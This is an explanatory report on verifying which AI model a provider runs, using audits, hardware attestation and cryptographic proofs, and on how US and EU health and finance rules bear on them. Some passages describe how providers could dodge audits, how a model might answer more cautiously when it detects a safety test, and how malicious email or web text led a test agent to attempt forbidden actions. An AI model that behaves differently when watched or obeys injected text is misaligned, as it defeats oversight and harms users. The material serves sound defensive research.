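The provider has to commit to its computation before it learns which requests the auditor will check. Otherwise it could answer with a cheaper model and, if audited, run the genuine model and look for intermediate numbers that fit the answer it had given. In Guo and colleagues' design, every answer therefore comes with a hash of the recorded scores. The records take about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete them after a deadline if nobody requests an audit.

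This order can also stop a provider from treating test prompts better than ordinary traffic. If customers can request an audit of any past answer, the provider has already committed to its answers on real traffic and has no separate test prompts to look for.

A provider might still try to commit to forged scores. Guo and colleagues argue that this would be pointless, because a provider with a cheap way to compute scores closer to the genuine model's could have used it to serve better answers for the same money. The argument applies to a provider that wants the best quality its reduced budget can buy, but not to one that wants to give a particular false answer.

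The order matters even more when an audit checks only part of a request. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's computation into chunks of roughly half a layer each. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, then proves a random selection of chunks, plus those that connect to the prompt and the answer.

If a hash of the provider's own commitments determines which chunks are checked, the provider can retry in private until the hash selects none of the fake ones. Song's FlashProve-Next makes extra checks to allow for this. Lim and Yong tested such retries on the small model GPT-2, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. With two fake chunks among 25, a random check of ten chunks should catch the provider 65% of the time, but a provider that could retry needed only three attempts on average to escape.

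Lim and Yong therefore require the random selection to come from outside the provider, after someone has recorded the provider's commitment. The selection could use a new random number chosen by the auditor, or a public source of randomness at a time fixed in advance. The provider must not be able to register several commitments and pick one later. It also needs to face a consequence for refusing to produce a proof, or it could refuse whenever the selection included a fake chunk.

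### Auditors who have the weights

If the model is open, an auditor can rerun it. This takes less computing time than the original inference, because a model can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it generated it. But because of rounding differences and random word choices, even an honest provider's answer may not match the rerun.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes the random choices reproducible. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. Many services choose a token by adding one of these numbers to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model scores "daily" at 2.0 and "weekly" at 1.5, and the seed gives 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider has to write "weekly". If it writes "daily", it gets a penalty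 score of 0.3, the gap between the two totals.

Rounding errors occasionally change which token is chosen, but in the tests over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A cheaper model produces more and larger mismatches. Within 300 tokens, the average penalty score separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The check requires no extra computation from the provider. It also needs no seed if the customer tells the service to always choose the most likely token, so anyone with the weights can already check providers of open models this way. Smaller changes are harder to detect, particularly if the provider and the auditor use different chips.

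Such checks can also catch mistakes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug that stopped its model from choosing the most likely tokens and so sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An honest provider could find such a bug sooner by rerunning a sample of its own traffic.

Other methods use *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, and the auditor reruns the model to check it. The paper reports 100% accuracy and no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues later found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. They propose a different fingerprint, based on random combinations of activations, that detects 4-bit compression from two tokens.

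Activation fingerprints don't show how the provider generated the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over the finished text, and send a valid fingerprint. This could still save money because a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text. The seed method would catch this because it checks each choice of token.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor check a provider's work without a graphics chip. The provider commits to the activations of every layer, and the auditor recomputes a few of those values from the weights. The auditor focuses on the layers that most affect the answer but sometimes picks others at random. Otherwise, the provider could predict which layers will be checked and cheat on the rest.

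### Auditors who do not have the weights

For closed models, the auditor can hold only a commitment to the weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider reveals only the weights and activations along one random path through the model, from an output back layer by layer to the prompt. At each step, the auditor checks that one activation follows from those before it.

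Checking isolated activations would be simpler, but similar models differ little in their early layers, so many checks would pass even when the models' final answers differed. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the researchers could tell the chat version from its base model on every path they sampled, and none of their attempts to forge a convincing record succeeded.

The guarantee is much weaker against a provider that falsifies only a small part of the computation. If it falsifies one activation in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Each audit also reveals some of the weights, which makes the method hard to use repeatedly on a closed model.

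Lim and Yong's partial proofs have a similar weakness. For Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 chunks, three of which they chose at random from 161 candidates. If only one candidate is false, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same kind of cheating to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Even if the auditor checked every request, the penalty would have to be 54 times the provider's gain to deter cheating, and 537 times if it checked one in ten.

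Those figures are for a provider that falsifies a single chunk, which saves it little. If half the chunks were false, three random checks would catch the provider about 87% of the time. However, the number of false chunks only roughly indicates how much the provider saves, as the skipped-layer loophole in Song's earlier method showed.

Partial proofs are also still slow. The proof for the 70B model took 21 minutes, and the integer inference before it took more than 13 hours on ordinary processors. Lim and Yong cut the proving time for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama from 99 to 15 seconds per request by proving twelve requests together. But the twelve shared one random selection, so they counted as only one audit. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method commercially.

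The detection rates below are not directly comparable, because each group chose its own models and its own ways of cheating.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the provider reveals | Reported cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TOPLOC* | The weights and a graphics chip | Fingerprint of the last layer | 141 ms for the provider, 81 ms for the auditor | 100% in its own tests, 83% in Baser and colleagues' |
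| Karvonen and colleagues, seed method | The weights and a graphics chip | The random seed | None for the provider; the auditor reruns the model | 4-bit compression, almost perfectly within 300 tokens |
| Baser and colleagues | The weights | Selected activations | 99 ms for the provider, 12 ms for the auditor | 96% |
| Anchuri and colleagues | A commitment to the weights | Some weights and activations | 6 ms to commit, 12 ms to check, 3.4 MB to download | Every substitute tested; at most 1 in 4,096 for one false activation in a layer of that width |
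| Lim and Yong | A commitment to the weights | Possibly some information about the weights | 21 minutes to prove, 46 seconds to check (70B model) | 1.9% for one false chunk |
| Guo and colleagues | A commitment to the weights and a TEE | Distances between probabilities | 400 to 900 times the inference, for audited requests only | 1.3% to 10.3% for 8-bit compression, 42% to 99% for a smaller model |

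### Auditing the bill

Auditors can also check hidden reasoning tokens. In CoIn, a system that Guo and colleagues describe, the provider commits to a numerical representation of each hidden token. An auditor can then check the number of tokens and whether the hidden text is relevant to the question and answer. Guo and colleagues point out that the provider could pass both checks by padding the reasoning with plausible text from a cheap model. Their own audit could in principle detect this padding, because the promised model would be unlikely to have produced it, but they did not test this separately.

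A correct token count does not guarantee a correct bill when a request passes through several companies. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents, which may call several models to complete one task. If an agent makes one 40-cent call and one 5-cent call, the router could charge for the first twice and leave out the second. Both receipts on the bill would be genuine, and the total would add up.

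The TokenProv system has the companies on each side of a handover sign a record of the call. The auditor matches every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt. If the router leaves out a call, the provider can submit its own copy of the record. The provider also has to show that the token count came from that call, using a TEE or a cryptographic proof. It commits to the necessary data before the bill is final and produces the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proof reduced the customer's delay from 1.2 seconds to about 9 milliseconds.

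TokenProv with signed receipts had little effect on capacity in the main speed test, running at 94% to 107% of the normal rate. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent claims that the researchers constructed with valid signatures. But a signature alone shows only that the provider stands by its count, and the stronger guarantee needs the TEE or the proof. The audit also covers only calls for which someone has submitted signed evidence, so companies could keep a call out of the audit by jointly concealing it.

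### Changes that save no money

The economic argument fails when someone cheats for a reason other than saving money. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attacks that raise its costs. But a government might press a provider to change what one journalist reads about an election, or an intruder might insert a flaw into the code that a model writes for one company. Neither would be trying to save money, so a penalty based on the savings would not deter them.

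Random audits would also be very unlikely to find such a change. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and alters 20 answers to one person, 3,000 random audits have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of including any of them. A provider could similarly hide a change in one chunk of a single request, since a partial proof that misses that chunk will pass.

A customer who suspects a particular answer could ask for a full proof of it, if the provider still has the records. Lim and Yong's design allows this, because the provider can later prove every chunk against its original commitments. Proving every chunk took 21 minutes with TinyLlama, compared with less than five for a sample of seven.

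But a victim of targeted tampering may have no reason to suspect any answer. If someone altered one of the clinic firm's 10,000 summaries, the firm would have only a 3% chance of finding it by auditing 300 of its own requests at random. For a 95% chance, the firm would have to check 9,500 summaries, so it might as well have all of them proved.

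## Would verification open health care and finance to more AI services?

Verification would probably open some work in health care and finance to hosted AI, mainly where a firm refuses to let any outsider read its data. It would do less elsewhere, because hospitals and banks already use AI services without it and their regulators mostly ask for contracts, testing and accountability, which a proof cannot supply.

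A hospital might hesitate to use an AI service because the provider could read its patients' records. An attestation from secure hardware addresses that worry. The hospital might also fear that the provider will replace the model its doctors tested, which a proof of model identity addresses. How useful either is depends on what the hospital has to show and to whom.

### What a hospital has to show

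The main US law on patient records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement with an outside AI vendor before sending it records. The vendor promises to use the records only for agreed purposes, protect them, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. HIPAA does not require the hospital to inspect the vendor's servers, but the hospital must act if it learns of a serious violation.

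An attestation can't replace a business associate agreement. Since 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, has treated cloud companies as business associates even if they hold only encrypted records and have no key. A provider of private inference would almost certainly need the same agreement as any other vendor.

Private inference could still help a hospital after a break-in. HIPAA does not require hospitals to notify patients about stolen records that were properly encrypted, as long as the key is safe. The attackers whom Dragos caught in November were apparently copying prompts as they arrived. If they had copied only encrypted requests, a hospital might not have had to report the breach.

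HHS proposed stricter security rules in January 2025. Under the proposal, vendors would confirm in writing at least once a year, based on an expert's analysis, that they had the required safeguards. An attestation could support that analysis, but a person would still have to sign a certificate.

Hospitals won't face this requirement soon. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* advises hospitals and vendors to keep following the existing rule. More than 100 health care organisations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, partly because of the cost of complying, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Their letter suggests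 that many hospitals would resist a new duty to collect better evidence from vendors, though they objected to the whole package and may not oppose the evidence itself.

Some AI tools are also medical devices, and for these the identity of the model matters more. The manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the device, and generally needs it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes and the tests each new version must pass.

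If a device sends X-rays to a model on the manufacturer's server, the hospital can't see whether the server runs the version the FDA reviewed. If the manufacturer had published that version's fingerprint, a proof could show that this version analysed a particular X-ray. A manufacturer that rents the model from an AI company might need such a proof even more than the hospital does, if the company could change the model without notice. But the proof could not show that a new version had passed the tests in the plan.

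### What a bank has to show

American bank regulators have long expected banks to test the models they use, including models they buy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance in April. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the main American guidance on testing bank models doesn't cover the kind of service that most work on verifiable inference is about.

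For other models, such as a purchased credit-scoring system, the guidance recommends that the bank learn how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it performs. The bank should then keep comparing the model's outputs with what happens. The regulators accept that vendors may keep their code and data secret. A proof of model identity could show that the bank was still using the model it had tested, though it would reveal nothing about the design or the data.

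The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against a bank whose poor model management leads it to break the law or take unsafe risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

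On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners to use when assessing banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements but indicates what examiners may ask about. For example, a bank may reassess an AI system after any material change and review its privacy arrangements when the model or provider changes.

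A bank can't respond to a model change it doesn't know about. If a provider committed to its weights and settings and later switched to another model, the bank's next check would fail, so the bank would know to repeat its tests. This is probably the most useful thing a proof of model identity could do for a bank, although a provider that reliably announced its updates would achieve much the same.

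Even when the model is known, the risk depends on how it is used. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple program allowed to start payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Examiners therefore also look at what the system is allowed to do and how closely people supervise it. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask about "kill switches" as well as suppliers in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions and document requests to use in examinations in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

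Separate guidance covers banks' relationships with all outside suppliers. Four federal regulators proposed a new version in September 2026, and the public has until 16 December to comment, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026). The regulators want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches". But a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). If an AI provider secretly used a cheaper model and a customer lost money, a failed proof might help the bank recover its costs from the provider, but the bank would still have to answer to the customer and the regulator.

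### European rules on resilience and data

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. Firms must keep a register of these suppliers. If a supplier supports an important function, the contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for ending the arrangement.

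An attestation could give the firm's auditors some of the evidence they need about data security. It is less relevant to DORA's main aim, which is to keep financial services running when technology fails. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells private inference, notes in its *Security Model* that whoever operates the servers can still stop or restart the protected environment. A bank could therefore lose service even if it had perfect evidence of which software handled its earlier requests.

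Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), hospitals and banks may use only suppliers that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper data protection, and they must be able to demonstrate their own compliance. Suppliers must accept audits and may not bring in another company without the customer's authorisation.

An attestation would be useful evidence here. Dragos found a router that passed some requests to an open marketplace without disclosing it. If a hospital's software encrypted each record so that only an approved program could read it, a seller on that marketplace would have received only scrambled text. The hospital would still need a legal ground for using health data, and patients would keep their rights over it, whichever computer processed the record.

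None of these rules requires a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation, and neither would fully satisfy any of them:

| Rule | What a proof of model identity adds | What an attestation adds | What the firm or supplier still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA on vendors | Very little | Evidence that the vendor's staff cannot read the records | A signed agreement and ordinary safeguards |
| FDA rules on changed devices | Evidence that the reviewed version ran | The same, if the approved program checks the weights | Tests and, for some changes, new permission |
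| US guidance on bank models, excluding generative AI | Evidence that the tested model is still in use | The same, if the approved program checks the weights | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards |
| US guidance on bank suppliers | A warning when the model changes | Evidence about who can read the data | Research on the supplier, a contract and supervision |
| DORA | A warning when the model changes | Some evidence about data security | Audit rights, backup arrangements and an exit plan |
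| GDPR | Very little | Evidence about confidentiality | A legal ground, a contract and respect for patients' or customers' rights |

### A service that drafts clinical notes

Suppose a hospital wants a service that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A phone sends the recording to the AI provider, where one model transcribes it and another drafts the notes. The doctor then corrects and signs them.

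The hospital's privacy officer would benefit most from verification. The provider could run both models in a TEE, and the phone could refuse to send the recording unless the attestation matched software that outside reviewers had approved. If the software was sound, the provider's staff could not listen to the consultation or read the notes. A patient who would never let a technology company hear about an addiction might accept this arrangement.

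A mathematical proof suits this job less well. In a 15-minute consultation, people speak about 2,250 words, or roughly 3,000 tokens, which is about three times FlashProve's limit. Sable can handle texts of that length, but it suits only open models. A proof of the writing model would also miss the speech model's mistakes in the recording step, unless the provider proved the speech model too. If the speech model transcribed "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the writing model could copy the wrong dose and the proof would still be valid.

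Doctors would have to find out how often such mistakes happen. Suppose they compare 300 drafts with the recordings and find no dangerous errors. If one draft in 100 contained such an error, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. But if it writes 1,000 notes a day, nearly ten of the drafts could still be dangerous, and it would depend on its doctors to catch them.

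This result applies only to the version the doctors tested. If the provider compressed the model a month later, the error rate might rise above 1%, and the 300 comparisons would no longer be good evidence of the model's accuracy. An attested program could detect such a change by checking the model in use against a fingerprint of the tested version, which takes little computation.

The hospital would learn much less about bias from the same test. If only 30 of the 300 patients spoke with a strong accent, finding no errors in their notes would rule out only error rates above about 10% among them. The service could be ten times as dangerous for them as for everyone else without the hospital noticing. The hospital would need to test more of these patients, and evidence about the provider's servers can't replace that testing.

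The hospital may also need the patient's consent to the recording, depending on local law, and a nod to a hurried question may not be enough. An attestation can let the doctor truthfully say that the company running the service can't listen, but it can't show that the patient understood or agreed.

Verification could also settle part of a liability dispute. If a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose and the patient is harmed, a proof or an attestation could establish whether the provider had used the promised model. If it had not, the hospital would have a much stronger claim against the provider. Otherwise, the doctor, the hospital and the provider would still have to settle, under the contract or in court, who should have caught the mistake and who pays.

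A tool that only takes notes would usually fall outside the FDA's device rules, but it could come under them if the provider added suggested diagnoses. A fingerprint would alert the hospital to the new version, but someone who understood the product would have to judge whether it had become a medical device.

### Cohere and TikTok's case for private inference

On 16 September 2026, Cohere launched a product based on this argument, an encrypted version of its Model Vault. Model Vault gives each customer a separate installation of Cohere's models. The encrypted version runs in TEEs on both the processor and the graphics chips, so neither Cohere nor the cloud company should be able to read the prompts.

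Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that firms with regulated data previously had to choose between the convenience of a hosted service and the control of running their own servers. Cohere makes the stronger claim in *Compliance*, a guide for customers, that worries about outside access "often block sensitive workloads from hosted AI", and says its design addresses them. The guide gives no figures for how often this happens.

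The guide also matches the product's features to HIPAA, the GDPR and SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing a company's security. The match is closest on confidentiality and weaker where Cohere links limited access to the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. That principle concerns how much personal data an organisation uses, and a hospital that sends an entire medical record when one page would do is using more than it needs, even inside a TEE. Cohere tells customers that the guide is not legal advice.

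For a regulated firm, the choice of processor may matter more, because it determines whether an auditor can check the attestation later. On Intel processors, a separate Intel service signs the attestation, so an examiner can still use it as independent evidence six months later. On AMD processors, Cohere's software signs the record with a temporary key, and nobody else can verify it afterwards. With either processor, the bank's own software can check the server before sending a customer's data.

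Cohere told Kerner that every request returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the hardware is checked each time or only when the system starts. Cohere also plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can confirm that it doesn't leak data, but until then customers have to take more on trust.

Cohere charges nothing extra for the encryption. It priced the encrypted version separately during the test phase, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. The free upgrade should encourage firms to try it, but sales will be little guide to what customers would pay for verification.

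TikTok makes a similar case for consumer products. At a privacy engineering conference in June 2026, two of its employees presented Private Verifiable Compute, an open-source system that processes prompts inside TEEs and lets users check the software. Sun and Guzzo (2026) argue in *Private AI* that new AI features may need sensitive personal data and run into privacy or compliance problems. They suggest that their system "could potentially unblock" such products.

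Sun and Guzzo use a private chatbot as their example, and their wording is suitably cautious. They observe that people with highly sensitive data expect protection similar to end-to-end encryption, which a normal AI server can't offer. That is a good reason to build the system, but it doesn't show that a bank or hospital would have bought an AI service if such a system had existed.

Neither Cohere's guide nor TikTok's slides names a hospital or bank that chose a service because of attestation, or a product that went ahead because of it. Both companies have an interest in arguing that verification would open these sectors to more AI services, and Cohere's product is only a few months old. More convincing evidence would be a hospital that rejected a hosted service over access to patient data, then accepted the same model once it ran in a TEE.

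### What holds regulated firms back

Many health care and finance firms already use AI without waiting for verification. Kang argues that the need to trust providers dampens demand for inference, but he gives no data, and his examples include health care applications that already rely on such providers to analyse patient records. The OCC likewise assumes in its framework that banks use AI for lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

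The most detailed evidence from banking comes from a meeting of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, organised it and published the conclusions with three other industry groups in *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026). According to the paper, nearly all financial institutions now rely on a few cloud companies and AI developers. Banks already use AI to read suppliers' documents, score risks and monitor the suppliers afterwards.

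The organisers chose the participants rather than conducting a survey. The participants, who included JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic, spoke anonymously. The trade groups also want lighter supervision, so they had a reason to stress how hard the current expectations are to meet. But the participants buy and sell such services, and they described their problems in some detail.

The participants complained that examiners apply the guidance on suppliers inconsistently and that banks lack bargaining power. Large AI and cloud companies often refuse to share test results, performance data or details of how they developed a model. They also resist audits and stronger contract terms. A bank can hardly threaten to leave if the few alternatives offer similar terms.

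Verification would give banks only part of what they want. A proof can show that a secret model produced an answer, which might satisfy a provider that refuses to reveal its weights. It can't show how the provider trained the model or how well it handles loan applications from people with unusual incomes. The bank could test the model on such applications itself, then use a fingerprint to check whether the provider still used the same version. That would help with another complaint from the meeting, that providers update AI models so often that a single check before purchase soon goes out of date.

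Participants at the meeting also discussed the companies that suppliers themselves rely on. A bank may have no contract with the company that runs its software vendor's AI model, and sometimes has no legal right to see the vendor's contract with that company. If the software encrypted each prompt for an approved TEE, the bank would depend less on the companies in between. The bank would still need a plan for failures and someone to review the program.

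Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the OCC sees problems in explaining advanced AI, protecting data, preventing cyberattacks and testing the models. Private inference partly addresses data protection, and a fingerprint lets people rely on test results for longer, but neither shows a customer why the bank refused a loan.

Fear of outside access changes what some companies buy. Kerner mentions reports that Nvidia, the data company Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. All three handle secrets, though none is a bank or hospital. Nvidia sent sensitive work to its own models instead, even though it makes the graphics chips that private inference relies on. A large company can often avoid the problem by keeping such work in-house.

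Attestation could make that option available for closed models too. NVIDIA has published a design in which the AI company sends its encrypted model to the customer's own data centre. The model runs in a TEE, so the customer can't copy the weights and the AI company can't see the data. Each side can check the software. A large bank may prefer this to a hosted service, since the bank also controls what goes into the logs.

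Small banks and clinics rarely have their own AI servers, so better evidence about hosted services could matter more to them. Their most likely alternative is certification by people. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft plan, would have independent assessors examine a supplier once and let many banks reuse the result. The assessors could read documents, test software and visit the supplier. Participation would be voluntary. Examiners would let a bank rely on the certificate when taking on a supplier, but the bank would remain responsible for managing the relationship.

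Such a certificate would cover things no hardware report can, including how a supplier handles complaints and incidents, but it would soon be out of date if the supplier changed its model every few weeks. If the assessors recorded the fingerprint of the software and model they examined, a small bank's computer could check with each request that the supplier was still using them. The bank could then benefit from an inspection it could not have paid for or negotiated alone.

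## Can a regulator confirm that a deployed AI service follows the rules?

A regulator can confirm that a provider is following a rule if compliance depends only on things a computer can compare, such as a model's fingerprint, a test score or the version of a filter. Researchers have built prototypes that produce evidence of each. But many rules depend on human judgement. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American proposals call for cryptographic evidence, even where it would work.

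### Turning a rule into conditions a computer can check

Suppose a law tells providers to serve only the version of a model that passed the safety tests, with its filter on. The filter is a program that reads prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A computer can check this rule only after someone has replaced its words with exact conditions:

For every request i: model(i) = h, score(h, T) ≥ s and filter(i) = g

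Here h is the fingerprint of the approved model, T is the set of tests, s is the pass mark and g is the fingerprint of the approved filter. Model(i) and filter(i) are the fingerprints of the model and filter that handled request i.

| Words in the rule | What the regulator has to fix in advance | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "the version" | One fingerprint for the weights, settings and system prompt | A published commitment |
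| "passed the safety tests" | The tests and the pass mark | An attestation from a TEE that ran the tests on that model |
| "with its filter on" | One fingerprint for the filter and its settings | An attestation that the program sends every answer through the filter |
| "serve only" | Which requests count, and the penalty for missing evidence | Attestations or proofs for live requests, some of them chosen at random |

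If h covers only the weights, a provider could pass the tests with a cautious system prompt and then remove the prompt. If g leaves out the filter's settings, the provider could keep the filter on but raise its threshold until it blocks nothing.

The hardest thing for a regulator to confirm is that the service follows the rules for every request. Even a million valid attestations do not rule out that another server answered a request without producing one. The regulator could require customers' software to reject answers that lack an attestation, and it could pose as a customer to check random requests. Neither measure would reveal a model that the provider runs only for itself.

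### Testing a secret model with secret questions

In a safety test, the provider doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the tester doesn't want to hand over its questions because the provider could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* describes how to run the test without either side seeing the other's material. Both sides encrypt their material for a TEE, which runs the test and reveals only the final score. The TEE then signs a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

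When the service starts, another TEE fetches this record and runs the model only if its fingerprint matches. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score. A customer who received a dangerous answer could show the answer and its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

The researchers tried this with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The TEE produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Using processor cores instead of a graphics chip therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the TEE roughly doubled it again. The researchers expect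 a protected graphics chip could bring the overhead down to about five times.

The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the full model 58.9%. This difference matters because the protocol lets a provider test a compressed copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. A regulator enforcing the rule above should not accept such a test, because the version that passed would not be the version in use.

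A genuine score can also mislead. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes that Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A model might similarly respond more cautiously to prompts that look like a safety test, and its fingerprint would be the same during testing and ordinary use.

Scaramuzza and colleagues propose ZKMLOps, a system that gives auditors zero-knowledge proofs. In their example, a bank has to show that its approved model produced certain credit scores. The bank commits to the model and to a set of inputs that the regulator has approved. It then proves that the model turned one of those inputs into a particular score. An auditor can check the proof months later without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker.

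For a credit model with 7,800 parameters, each proof took about 0.7 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. Producing a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proofs for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds. But Llama 4 Maverick, the model in FlashProve's main test, has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these image models.

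A large quantum computer could break the proof system in the example and let someone forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk because they expect this kind of audit to matter for only five to ten years. For records that must last longer, they suggest a different type of proof.

A more immediate weakness is that the proofs concern the model the bank committed to, which may not be the one it uses for customers. A dishonest bank could keep producing valid proofs about the approved model while another model made its lending decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest closing it with attestation of the running service, or with a record that ties every real decision to the commitment. A law that let a rejected applicant demand a proof of the decision on their own application would close the gap for that applicant.

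### Proving that a filter ran

For *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. A TEE runs an open-source program that passes the agent's prompts and answers through a filter. The developer loads its agent into this program and can keep the agent's design secret. For each answer, the TEE can sign the program's fingerprint together with a hash of the prompt and the answer.

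The researchers simulated cheating by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation or the answer. The user's check caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE slowed the filter and the agent by about a third on average, and signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much to rent as a basic one, but that was only $0.19 an hour.

Proof that a filter ran is worth little if the filter is poor. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. In their test, it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer could also download the filter and try different wordings until dangerous answers got through. The researchers therefore warn against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

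Their prototype also ran Llama Guard outside the TEE, on a service reached through OpenRouter. The attestation showed that the program had requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not which model had supplied it. If the host had substituted a cheaper model, the filter would have weakened without any change in the attestation. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services.

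### Finding hidden steering

Even a provider that runs the right model and filter can influence answers by changing word probabilities as the model writes. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows that testing a service from outside cannot reveal whether this is happening.

Suppose a model recommends brands A and B equally often. The provider could multiply A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4, so that the service recommends A 80% of the time. Another model might recommend A 80% of the time because of its training alone. A tester who sees only the answers can measure the bias but cannot tell what caused it. The cause could matter legally, because a secret payment from brand A might break advertising rules, while a bias that nobody paid for might not.

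Camargo proposes that a TEE sign the time and the fingerprints of the weights, the steering rules, the settings for choosing words and the serving software. The provider would log every change, and authorised auditors would read the steering rules. Such a record would have covered the hidden steering that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 and then withdrew.

Camargo doesn't claim that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial ends. He also accepts that attestation cannot show whether a steering policy is fair or lawful, so the auditors who read the policy have to judge that.

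### Rules that need a judge

An experiment with AI agents shows how exact and open-ended rules differ in practice. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where a company can try out an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A planning model first lists the actions the user's task requires, and a monitor checks each action against the list before allowing it. The TEE signs a log of every action and decision, which several regulators can check without seeing the model's weights.

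The monitor blocked every action outside the list that malicious text in an email or web page led the agent to attempt, and it never blocked an action on the list. It could not observe what happened inside a tool, so it needed help from the operating system to stop misuse there. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the forbidden operations, and added restrictions on the server stopped the rest. The attestation does not yet directly show that those restrictions are on.

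The monitor could not enforce privacy law in the same way. A hospital's agent may be acting lawfully if it sends a patient's test results to an insurer to arrange payment, but may be breaking the law if it sends them to a marketing company. KNOX uses another language model to judge such cases under the GDPR or HIPAA.

Depending on which model ran the agent, the judge blocked 81.8% to 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. These were simulated cases that the researchers labelled themselves, and real ones would probably be less clear. KNOX's checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the TEE's own overhead. An attestation can show which judge model reached a verdict, but a lawyer may still disagree with the verdict.

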